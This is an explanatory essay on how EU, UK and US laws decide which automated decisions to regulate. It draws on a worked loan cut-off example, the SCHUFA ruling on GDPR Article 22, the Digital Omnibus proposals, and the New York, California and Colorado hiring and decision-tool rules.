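# Where law draws the line around AI decisions that count as moral choices

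## Value choices inside machine decisions, and how laws choose which ones to examine

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler computer programs to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a place in a treatment queue. Carmakers use them to drive cars. Laws in Europe and the United States impose duties for some of these decisions, such as testing the system or letting a person review the result. Each law sets a threshold, a test that a system or decision must meet before the law's duties apply.

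Many machine decisions also involve a choice between competing interests. A decision is value-laden when it determines whose interests count for how much, or which of two errors is worse, and facts alone cannot settle the matter. For example, before a self-driving car can drive, somebody has to decide how much risk a pedestrian should bear to spare the passengers a hard stop, and knowing the distance between the car and the pedestrian does not answer that question.

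### A loan cut-off in numbers

Suppose a lender uses a program that accurately estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 have a 97% chance of repaying, 300 have a 90% chance, 200 have an 80% chance and 100 have a 60% chance. The lender must pick a cut-off, the lowest chance of repayment at which it will lend.

| Cut-off | Loans made | Loans not repaid | Applicants refused who would have repaid |
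|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 400 | 12 | 490 |
| 90% | 700 | 42 | 220 |
| 80% | 900 | 82 | 60 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 122 | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off from 90% to 80% gives loans to 160 more people who will repay and leaves the lender with 40 more bad debts, a ratio of four to one. People will prefer the lower cut-off if they think a bad debt is less than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the higher one if they think it is more than four times as bad. More data would not settle this disagreement, since both sides already agree on every number in the table. A better program would reduce both kinds of error, but unless it were perfect the lender would still have to weigh one against the other.

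*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the general rule using the example of a program that helps decide whether a donated kidney stays in the standard order of offers or leaves it. Let the loss from wrongly keeping a kidney in the order be 1, and the loss from wrongly taking it out be β. If p is the probability that the kidney belongs in the order, keeping it there has an expected loss of 1 − p and taking it out has an expected loss of βp. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when p is above 1/(1 + β). The paper tests values of β from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the cut-off from 91% to 10%. Someone has to choose β before the formula can give a cut-off. For the lender, β is how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a bad debt. If β is one-fifth, the cut-off is 83% and the lender makes 700 loans. If β is one-third, the cut-off is 75% and the lender makes 900.

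A lender that sets its cut-off to maximize profit is taking a position on whose interests count, even if its accounting is correct. Suppose it loses ten times as much on a bad debt as it earns on a good loan. The formula then gives a cut-off of 91%, so the most profitable policy is to lend to the top 400 applicants and refuse 490 people who would have repaid. This calculation counts those 490 people only as lost income for the lender and gives no weight to how the refusal affects them. That may be a defensible way for a business to behave, but the accounting does not justify it.

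Leaving the program on its usual setting doesn't avoid the choice either. Programmers commonly treat any probability of 0.5 or more as a yes. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this a convention without a clear principle behind it. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), 0.5 is correct if the probabilities are accurate and the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, which treats both errors as equally bad. On that setting, our invented lender would lend to all 1,000 applicants.

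### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science debated this point long before machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientific method itself involves ethical judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner's argument rests on accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of the method, while earlier arguments pointed to scientists' choice of problems and their human biases. He found those arguments weak because an opponent could reply that choosing problems comes before science and that bias spoils it.

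Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted the inference but rejected the premise that scientists should accept hypotheses. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing consequences, scientists should instead report probabilities and let each user decide. In his example, a physician about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey need different degrees of confidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A scientist who accepts or rejects that hypothesis once and for all cannot serve both.

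Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection among the weightiest against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. The dispute continues. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but makes a new case for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise governments. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same concern to tests of machine learning, where wrongly concluding that programs can predict people's life outcomes could misdirect public money, and wrongly concluding that they cannot could deprive people of better policies.

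This dispute matters little for machine decisions, though, because Jeffrey's reply moves the value judgment from whoever estimates the probability to whoever acts. A firm that only sells repayment estimates can perhaps claim the position of Jeffrey's scientist, but a lender that approves and refuses people cannot. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds the same division into a test for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some questions specify how bad it would be to miss an event but not how bad it would be to intervene needlessly. The correct answer to these is to report a probability, point out the missing information and make no decision.

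### One choice in design, many outcomes in use

The lender chooses its cut-off once, and thousands of refusals may follow from it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the cut-off as an adjustable parameter that reflects the priorities of a given use. Designers or managers usually set it, and they do so before any particular person applies.

Laws mostly apply to individual decisions, uses and products rather than to the value choices inside them, such as where a lender sets its cut-off. Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to a decision about one person. The EU AI Act, whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attaches its main duties to uses and products. An applicant who contests a lender's refusal can show that it had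 her income wrong, but she will find it much harder to show that the cut-off was wrong, because her file contains nothing about the other 219 people it wrongly excluded.

Some provisions of the AI Act come close to examining the design choice. Annex IV (European Union, 2024) requires developers of high-risk systems (those subject to the Act's main duties) to document what a system is "designed to optimise for" and the trade-offs they made to comply. Article 9 requires them to test against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance and to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no scale for that judgment. A developer could satisfy the wording with a cut-off of either 90% or 80%, provided it could defend its choice as appropriate to the system's purpose.

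### The parts of a threshold

A legal threshold can specify up to five things: the technology it covers, the use, the effect and who is affected, the level of human involvement, and who decides whether a case meets the test.

The GDPR refers to "automated processing", a term broad enough to include a simple spreadsheet rule. The AI Act covers only an "AI system", which must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a fixed income, using a rule its staff wrote, may therefore fall under the GDPR but not the AI Act.

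The AI Act looks mainly at a system's use, which the developer has considerable power to define. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider, the party that develops it and puts it on the market, states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Effect matters more in Article 22 of the GDPR, which requires a legal effect on the person concerned or a similarly significant one. Instead of effect, the AI Act uses risk, which it defines as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, stresses that the Act's general scope, as well as a system's risk level, determines which rules apply.

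Designers also control whether a person takes part in a decision. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* describes systems with two cut-offs. The program accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Suppose our lender automatically approves applicants at 90% and above, automatically refuses those below 80%, and sends the 200 in between to a loan officer. A law that applied only where no human took part would cover 800 of the 1,000 decisions, and the lender could quickly change that number by moving the cut-offs.

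Under Article 6(4) of the AI Act, a provider that thinks its system is not high-risk, despite having a listed use, makes that assessment itself, documents it and registers the system. National authorities may ask for the documents. Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify who decides whether it applies, so in practice the organisation making the automated decision judges that first.

### What follows from crossing one

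The heaviest consequence is a ban, and Article 5 of the AI Act bans, among other things, predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Two further bans, on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The next level is assessment, which requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks, reduce them and test the system before they sell it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties.

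The law also gives rights to the person affected. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR* (2022) treats as a separate protection from the limits in Article 22. Where Article 22 permits an automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, state a point of view and contest the result. All these rights can be met without anyone reconsidering the value choice. For example, a loan officer can review a decision by rechecking the applicant's income and then applying the same 90% cut-off.

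The European Commission classes the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU as minimal or no risk, and the AI Act has no rules for that class. The examples in *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, include spam filters and personalised product suggestions. Even a spam filter's designer makes a small value choice about how many legitimate messages to risk losing in order to block junk. Systems in this class can still fall under other laws, such as the GDPR, which the AI Act expressly leaves in force.

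### Statutes, regulations, guidance and rulings

The legal weight of a threshold depends on the kind of text that contains it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In most countries, a regulation is a set of binding rules that a ministry or agency writes under a statute. In Germany, for example, a 2021 statute created the basic conditions for driverless cars on public roads, and a ministry's regulation, in a draft that the Bundestag published, added technical requirements and permit procedures. In the EU, however, a "regulation" is itself legislation, so the European Parliament (2026) had to agree the text of the regulation amending the AI Act with the Council, the body of member state governments.

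Official guidance explains how an authority reads the law but does not replace the law's words. For example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells readers in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that Article 22 covers processing that "significantly affects you". The article's wording is "similarly significantly", which ties the effect to the seriousness of a legal one. If someone litigates over the missing word, a court decides what the article means, and lower courts and regulators must follow the highest court's reading. Many governments have so far issued only non-binding ethics guidelines and recommendations for AI, which Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts with the EU's decision to make binding rules.

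### Five views of where the line belongs

None of these laws uses "moral choice" as a legal category. Article 3 of the AI Act defines more than sixty terms, but "moral choice" is not among them. Germany's driverless-car statute comes closest, but even there *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* refers to the "(non-)regulation of moral dilemmas". Legislators have settled on five substitutes for the idea of a moral choice, so comparing these laws means comparing those substitutes.

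1. The law should examine decisions that seriously affect a person and that no human made, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
2. It should examine decisions that a machine heavily influences, even if a person signs them, an approach found in American state and city laws.
3. It should examine the uses on a fixed list, which is how the EU AI Act sorts most systems into its tiers.
4. It should state the moral rule itself, as Germany does by forbidding driverless cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash.
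5. It should judge whether the machine is safe overall and leave its separate moral choices alone, the course that UN and British rules on automated driving take.

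## First view: examine decisions that seriously affect a person and that no human made

Article 22 of the GDPR rests on the idea that a machine alone should not decide a serious matter for a person who has no human to turn to. The idea is older than modern AI. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR replaced, gave people a similar right.

### Why a person might want a human to decide

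The best argument for this view starts from how credit scoring works. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, introduces and reprints the EU Court of Justice's first ruling on Article 22, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The judgment describes scoring as based on the assumption that a person will probably behave as others with comparable characteristics did.

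With a cut-off of 90%, the invented lender refuses 300 of its 1,000 applicants, including 220 who would have repaid. Its program cannot pick out those 220, because it has already used all the data it has on them to calculate their scores. A loan officer who talks to an applicant may learn something missing from the data, such as that she started a better-paid job last week.

A loan officer is also answerable in a way that a program is not, because she can give reasons, listen to a reply and change her mind. If a program refuses someone and nobody reviews the refusal, the lender's staff can truthfully say that none of them decided. A fault in a program can also harm more people than a careless loan officer can, because it may affect every applicant the program scores, and several lenders may buy their scores from the same agency. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the numbered explanations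 that precede its articles, companies should guard against inaccurate data, errors and discriminatory effects.

An applicant whom a program wrongly rejected would have reason to want a hearing even if the program made fewer mistakes than loan officers do. The argument for hearings assumes that a human reviewer can reach a different result and sometimes will, which researchers have tested in experiments. Hearings also cost money, and borrowers may end up paying for them. The applicants who argue their case best are not always the ones who would repay.

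### Article 22, step by step

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". The Court of Justice reads this as three conditions, all of which must be met for the article to apply.

There must be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. Under recital 71, a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

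The article applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities said a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. They called for meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This interpretation comes from the guidelines, as the article itself contains only the word "solely".

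The effect must be legal or similarly significant. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal position, for example by ending a benefit. A refusal of credit can be similarly significant, as recital 71 shows, but the article doesn't list such effects or set a minimum sum of money.

The Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22(1) is "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if the person never invokes it. This settled a disagreement among lawyers about whether a "right not to be subject" to such decisions meant that the person first had to object. A lender therefore has to qualify for an exception before it starts refusing people automatically.

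The article has three exceptions. A company may automate a serious decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- an EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person explicitly consents.

Consent is a poor basis for credit decisions. Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that consent is invalid if a person would probably suffer for withholding it, because it is not freely given. Most lenders must therefore rely on the contract exception or on legislation.

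The contract exception depends on what counts as "necessary". Our invented lender could hire enough loan officers to decide all 1,000 applications, so on a strict reading it does not need a program to make loan contracts. Under the 2018 guidelines, which are less strict, an employer with an exceptionally high number of applications for one job may need a program to remove the irrelevant ones. That leaves a wide range of cases unsettled between an employer with tens of thousands of applications and a lender with 1,000.

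Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards. Recital 71 also includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, but Article 22 does not. Article 22(4) sets stricter limits for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions. A company may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set down in law, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case.

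### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private company that supplies lenders with predictions about whether consumers will pay. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

SCHUFA gave her an outline of its methods and her score, which *To Score Is to Decide* (Genicot, 2023) reports as 85.96%. Taken at face value, that means about six in seven people with her score pay what they owe. SCHUFA refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

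OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in the law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

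The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that SCHUFA's scoring could be a decision in its own right. It found the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. To assess the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" where the score is too low. An agency that calculates a score therefore makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract.

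The Court declined to treat the score as mere preparation because scoring would then escape the limits and safeguards of Article 22 despite its significant effect on people. (The AI Act, by contrast, exempts some preparatory work.) Noguera reports that companies had believed they could stay outside Article 22 by having a person take the final step. She writes that a bank employee took that step in OQ's case, although the Court's account of the facts mentions only a "third party". On the Court's reasoning, an employee's involvement makes little difference to SCHUFA, because the test is how far the score determined the refusal.

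SCHUFA's defence resembles Jeffrey's answer to Rudner, that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The Court rejected this as a legal defence for a company whose customers almost always follow its probabilities. But its ruling puts the legal duties on the company that estimates the probability, while the lender usually chooses the cut-off and so decides how many wrongful refusals to accept for each bad debt avoided. The lender's refusal may also fall under Article 22 if nobody there meaningfully considers it, but the Wiesbaden court had asked only about the score.

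SCHUFA could continue scoring people if an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court thought the only available exception was a law authorising the scoring. It doubted that the existing German provision qualified, because that provision regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies calculate them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### How much reliance is "strong" reliance?

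The Court did not define "strongly" with a number. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score meets the test, but one that refuses 70% of them might not. Even a very high refusal rate can be misleading. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores may be following the score, or it may be checking each applicant's income and debts itself and mostly reaching the same conclusion. Finding out would require examining cases where the score and the rest of the file supported different decisions. The Court of Justice did not need to do this because it took the facts as the Wiesbaden court had found them.

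Boardman and Lölfing, who advise companies at the law firm Bird & Bird, consider those facts doubtful. In their experience, credit agencies typically insist in their contracts that lenders should not base a decision solely on the score. They conclude that the ruling rests on "a questionable premise" and will be hard to apply. Their doubt is fair, but a contract clause is weak evidence of what lenders do. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to include such a clause whether or not lenders follow it.

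Genicot welcomes the ruling but finds a different problem in it. The same score can count as a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another bank weighs it with other factors. The agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know which banks, employers or insurers will buy the score or how they will use it. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores.

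That solution would give agencies certainty, but it would define "decision" very broadly, because an agency would be making a serious decision about someone even if no lender ever looked at her score. It might be simpler to require an explanation of every score, as the American law does, and to keep Article 22 for cases in which a score determines the outcome.

Commentators also disagree about how far the ruling extends beyond credit. Noguera expects it to affect health, insurance, housing and employment, where organisations also rely heavily on automated assessments. Boardman and Lölfing think regulators have exaggerated its reach, and argue that it covers only suppliers whose output weighs heavily in a decision that could significantly affect someone. They also think courts could treat a case differently if it lacks the information gap that troubled the Court, as might happen when one company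 both calculates a score and acts on it. But this would help such a company little, because its own refusals could still be automated decisions in the ordinary sense.

The Court of Justice also did not examine the contract exception, because the Wiesbaden court had assumed that it did not apply. Boardman and Lölfing think a company could still argue that the score is necessary for the lender and the borrower to enter into their contract.

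### What a company must explain

SCHUFA had told OQ very little about how it reached her score, and the 2023 ruling did not specify how much SCHUFA should have disclosed. The Court of Justice addressed that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria showed that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, but the agency cited trade secrecy.

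The Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

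It also limited the trade secrets defence. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake. SCHUFA outlined its methods to OQ and then refused to say more. That response would now be difficult to defend unless an authority or court had agreed to the secrecy.

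Suppose our invented lender rejects an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. It tells her that an extra €300 of monthly income would have brought her to 90%, the cut-off. She can check whether the lender had her income right, or apply again after a pay rise. But she still doesn't know why the cut-off is 90% rather than 80%. If the explanation comes from a scoring agency, it may not mention a cut-off, since each lender can set its own.

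### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received royal assent on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D. The government brought them into force on 5 February 2026.

The new articles leave the threshold much as it was. They apply to a "significant decision", meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect, if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The British text is stricter than the EU's in this respect, because it includes a test that the EU leaves to guidance. However, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and as a similarly significant effect, so a future government could change the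 threshold without a new Act.

The main change is that a British company no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent to automate most significant decisions. It can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. In every case the company must tell the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

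Someone who holds the view behind Article 22 could accept this law because it guarantees the recourse to a human that the view requires. A critic would reply that recourse after a decision helps only people who realise what happened and have the time and confidence to object, while a prohibition is supposed to protect everyone without their having to act.

OQ's case does not fully support either side. She had to pursue her complaint for more than five years to get a ruling, which suggests that individual recourse can be slow and demanding. But Article 22's prohibition was in place throughout those years and SCHUFA kept scoring people, so a prohibition also needs someone to enforce it.

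British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the Court of Justice's decisions had stopped binding them. It is therefore an open question whether a British credit agency's score can count as a "decision" under the new articles.

### The European Commission's proposal

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that shows the member states' changes to the Commission's text. The new article would state that a serious decision may be fully automated "only where" one of the three existing grounds applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

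"Prohibited unless" and "permitted only where" logically allow the same decisions, but the wording could matter in doubtful cases because EU courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. If the article no longer stated a right, a company could argue that the three grounds were ordinary conditions and need not be read narrowly. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

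The Commission's addition to the contract exception would probably have a larger effect. A decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Our lender would no longer have to explain why it did not hire more loan officers. It would still have to show that it needed the decision to make the contract, but any lender can show that about a credit check.

The Commission says the change is meant to provide legal certainty, and supporters of the change have a good argument. A human could in principle make almost any decision that a program makes. If that were enough to rule out automation, the contract exception would apply to almost nothing, and legislators presumably meant it to have some effect.

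Critics can answer that the present wording does not require such an extreme reading, as the guidelines' example of the swamped employer shows. A court can ask whether human decisions would be practicable in the circumstances, but the Commission's text would remove that question. Under its accompanying recital, companies should choose the less intrusive option "when several equally effective automated processing solutions exist", which compares programs only with each other and not with human decision-makers.

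| Rule | Starting point | Grounds for automating a serious decision | Can it matter that a human could decide instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, in force | Prohibited, with exceptions | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Yes, under the contract exception |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permitted on conditions | The same three | No |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Mostly permitted, with safeguards | Almost any lawful ground, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Not as a general condition |

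For contracts, the Commission's proposal would bring the EU closer to the British position. Companies could automate routine decisions on credit or insurance and offer a human reviewer to people who asked for one. The two systems would differ more outside contracts, where an EU company would still need an authorising law or explicit consent.

### Where the Council and Parliament stand

The Council soon moved away from the rewrite. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the February draft. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also says that the proposal to weaken the article is gone.

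The point about contracts seems to have lasted longer. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, has a revised recital on Article 22 that restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But the recital also appears to keep the Commission's statement that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

A recital can influence how a court reads an article, but it cannot override the article's words, so this sentence would help companies less than the Commission's amendment would. Some supporters of reform dislike this way of legislating. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues more generally that the Council is cutting the operative text, adding to the recitals and giving more power of interpretation to regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.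 The criticism has some merit for Article 22, because a company that relied on the recital would have to wait to learn whether its data protection authority, and eventually the Court of Justice, agreed.

The member states missed an agreement planned for the end of June when a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. Their ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the same day. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The German objections he describes concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions.

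The mandate probably leaves the prohibition in Article 22 in place. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarises the mandate's main changes to the GDPR, including those on personal data, biometric checks and AI training, but does not mention automated decisions. A return to the Commission's rewrite would have been a striking reversal, which a summary would be unlikely to omit. A single sentence in a recital is much easier to leave out, so it is uncertain whether the point about contracts survived from May to October.

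The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves safeguards on automated decision-making, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That draft may change considerably. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports more than 1,000 amendments to the file. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's camps in early October as still far apart.

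Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Until the two institutions adopt a common text, Article 22 continues to apply in its 2016 wording, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

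## Second view: examine decisions that a machine heavily influences

A program can largely determine a decision even when a person takes the last step. On the second view, legal duties should depend on how much the program influenced the result, regardless of who took that step. The Court of Justice moved towards this view in the SCHUFA case when it treated a score as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. New York City, California and Colorado have each tried to define how much influence is enough.

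### Why the amount of influence might matter

A company can escape a rule that covers only fully automated decisions by adding a person. Suppose our invented lender pays a clerk to look at each of its 300 refusals for ten seconds before sending them. This takes 50 minutes, changes no results and lets the lender say that a human took part. Regulators can answer, as the EU's authorities did, that only meaningful involvement counts. But then they have to find out how much thought the clerk gave each file, and the lender holds most of the evidence.

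Large employers often cannot consider each job application carefully. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and said it needed data analytics to process them. It gave these figures in a public comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a page about a hiring rule by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Spending five minutes on each application would take about 30,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly 17 full-time recruiters. An employer that cannot spare that many recruiters will depend heavily on its software, even if a recruiter signs every rejection.

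Influence is hard to measure. Suppose a recruiter sees a computer-generated score for each of 500 applicants for a job and picks 50 to interview. Without the scores, she would have picked 30 of the same people and 20 others. The scores therefore changed the outcome for 40 applicants, 20 who gained an interview and 20 who lost one. That is 8% of the applicants, but 40% of the interview places went to different people. A legislator setting a numerical limit would have to choose between these measures, and an employer would have to run the selection twice to calculate either. The three American laws instead describe the role of the program's output in words, and none requires this calculation.

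### New York City: the weightiest factor

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On that wording alone, it might cover any score that a recruiter found very useful.

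The city's department narrowed the phrase in a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer now meets the test only if it:

- relies solely on the output, "with no other factors considered", in the words that the National Law Review quotes;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
- uses the output to overrule or modify conclusions that it drew from other factors.

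Another article in the National Law Review concludes that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one.

The result of the weight test depends on how an employer divides up its criteria. Suppose the score counts for 40% and the CV for 60%. The CV outweighs the score, so the tool falls outside the law. If the employer instead lists education, experience and skills separately, at 20% each, the score becomes the criterion with the most weight and the law applies, although the same people get interviews. Many recruiters don't use percentages, in which case the employer has to judge for itself which factor weighed most.

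The law covers decisions on hiring and promotion. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, an employer that uses a covered tool must obtain an independent bias audit, tell affected applicants and employees about the tool, and publish information about the audit on its website. The audit compares the tool's results across sexes and ethnic groups. None of these duties gives a rejected applicant the right to have a person reconsider her case.

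### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

California's privacy statute required the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write rules on automated decision-making technology but did not define the term, as the National Law Review notes. The agency narrowed its definition with each draft.

The December 2023 draft, which the software company Syrenis reproduces, covered any system that used computation to make a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking", even as part of a larger process. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) required the technology to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that its output was "a key factor". The 2024 text gave the example of a score that a reviewer used as "a primary factor". This was still wider than New York's test, because a decision can have several key factors but usually only one that outweighs all the others.

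In May 2025, the agency removed facilitation altogether. The final regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and they define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

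The word "substantially" therefore has less effect than it appears to. If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the regulations don't cover the tool, however often she agrees with its output. California started with the second view and ended close to the first, although its conditions for human involvement are more detailed than the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify the work for businesses and come closer to other jurisdictions, and that it may revisit the definition. Politics probably mattered too, since the National Law Review reports that industry groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom intensely opposed the earlier draft.

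California's regulations apply to decisions that provide or deny people financial services, housing, education, work, pay or health care. The CPPA dropped insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from its earlier list. Before using a covered tool, a business must assess the risks and notify people. It must also let them opt out and, on request, explain the tool's logic and the outcome. Exceptions to the right to opt out include some hiring decisions and businesses that offer an appeal to a human. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

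### Colorado: more than a trivial factor

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. It would have required their users to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

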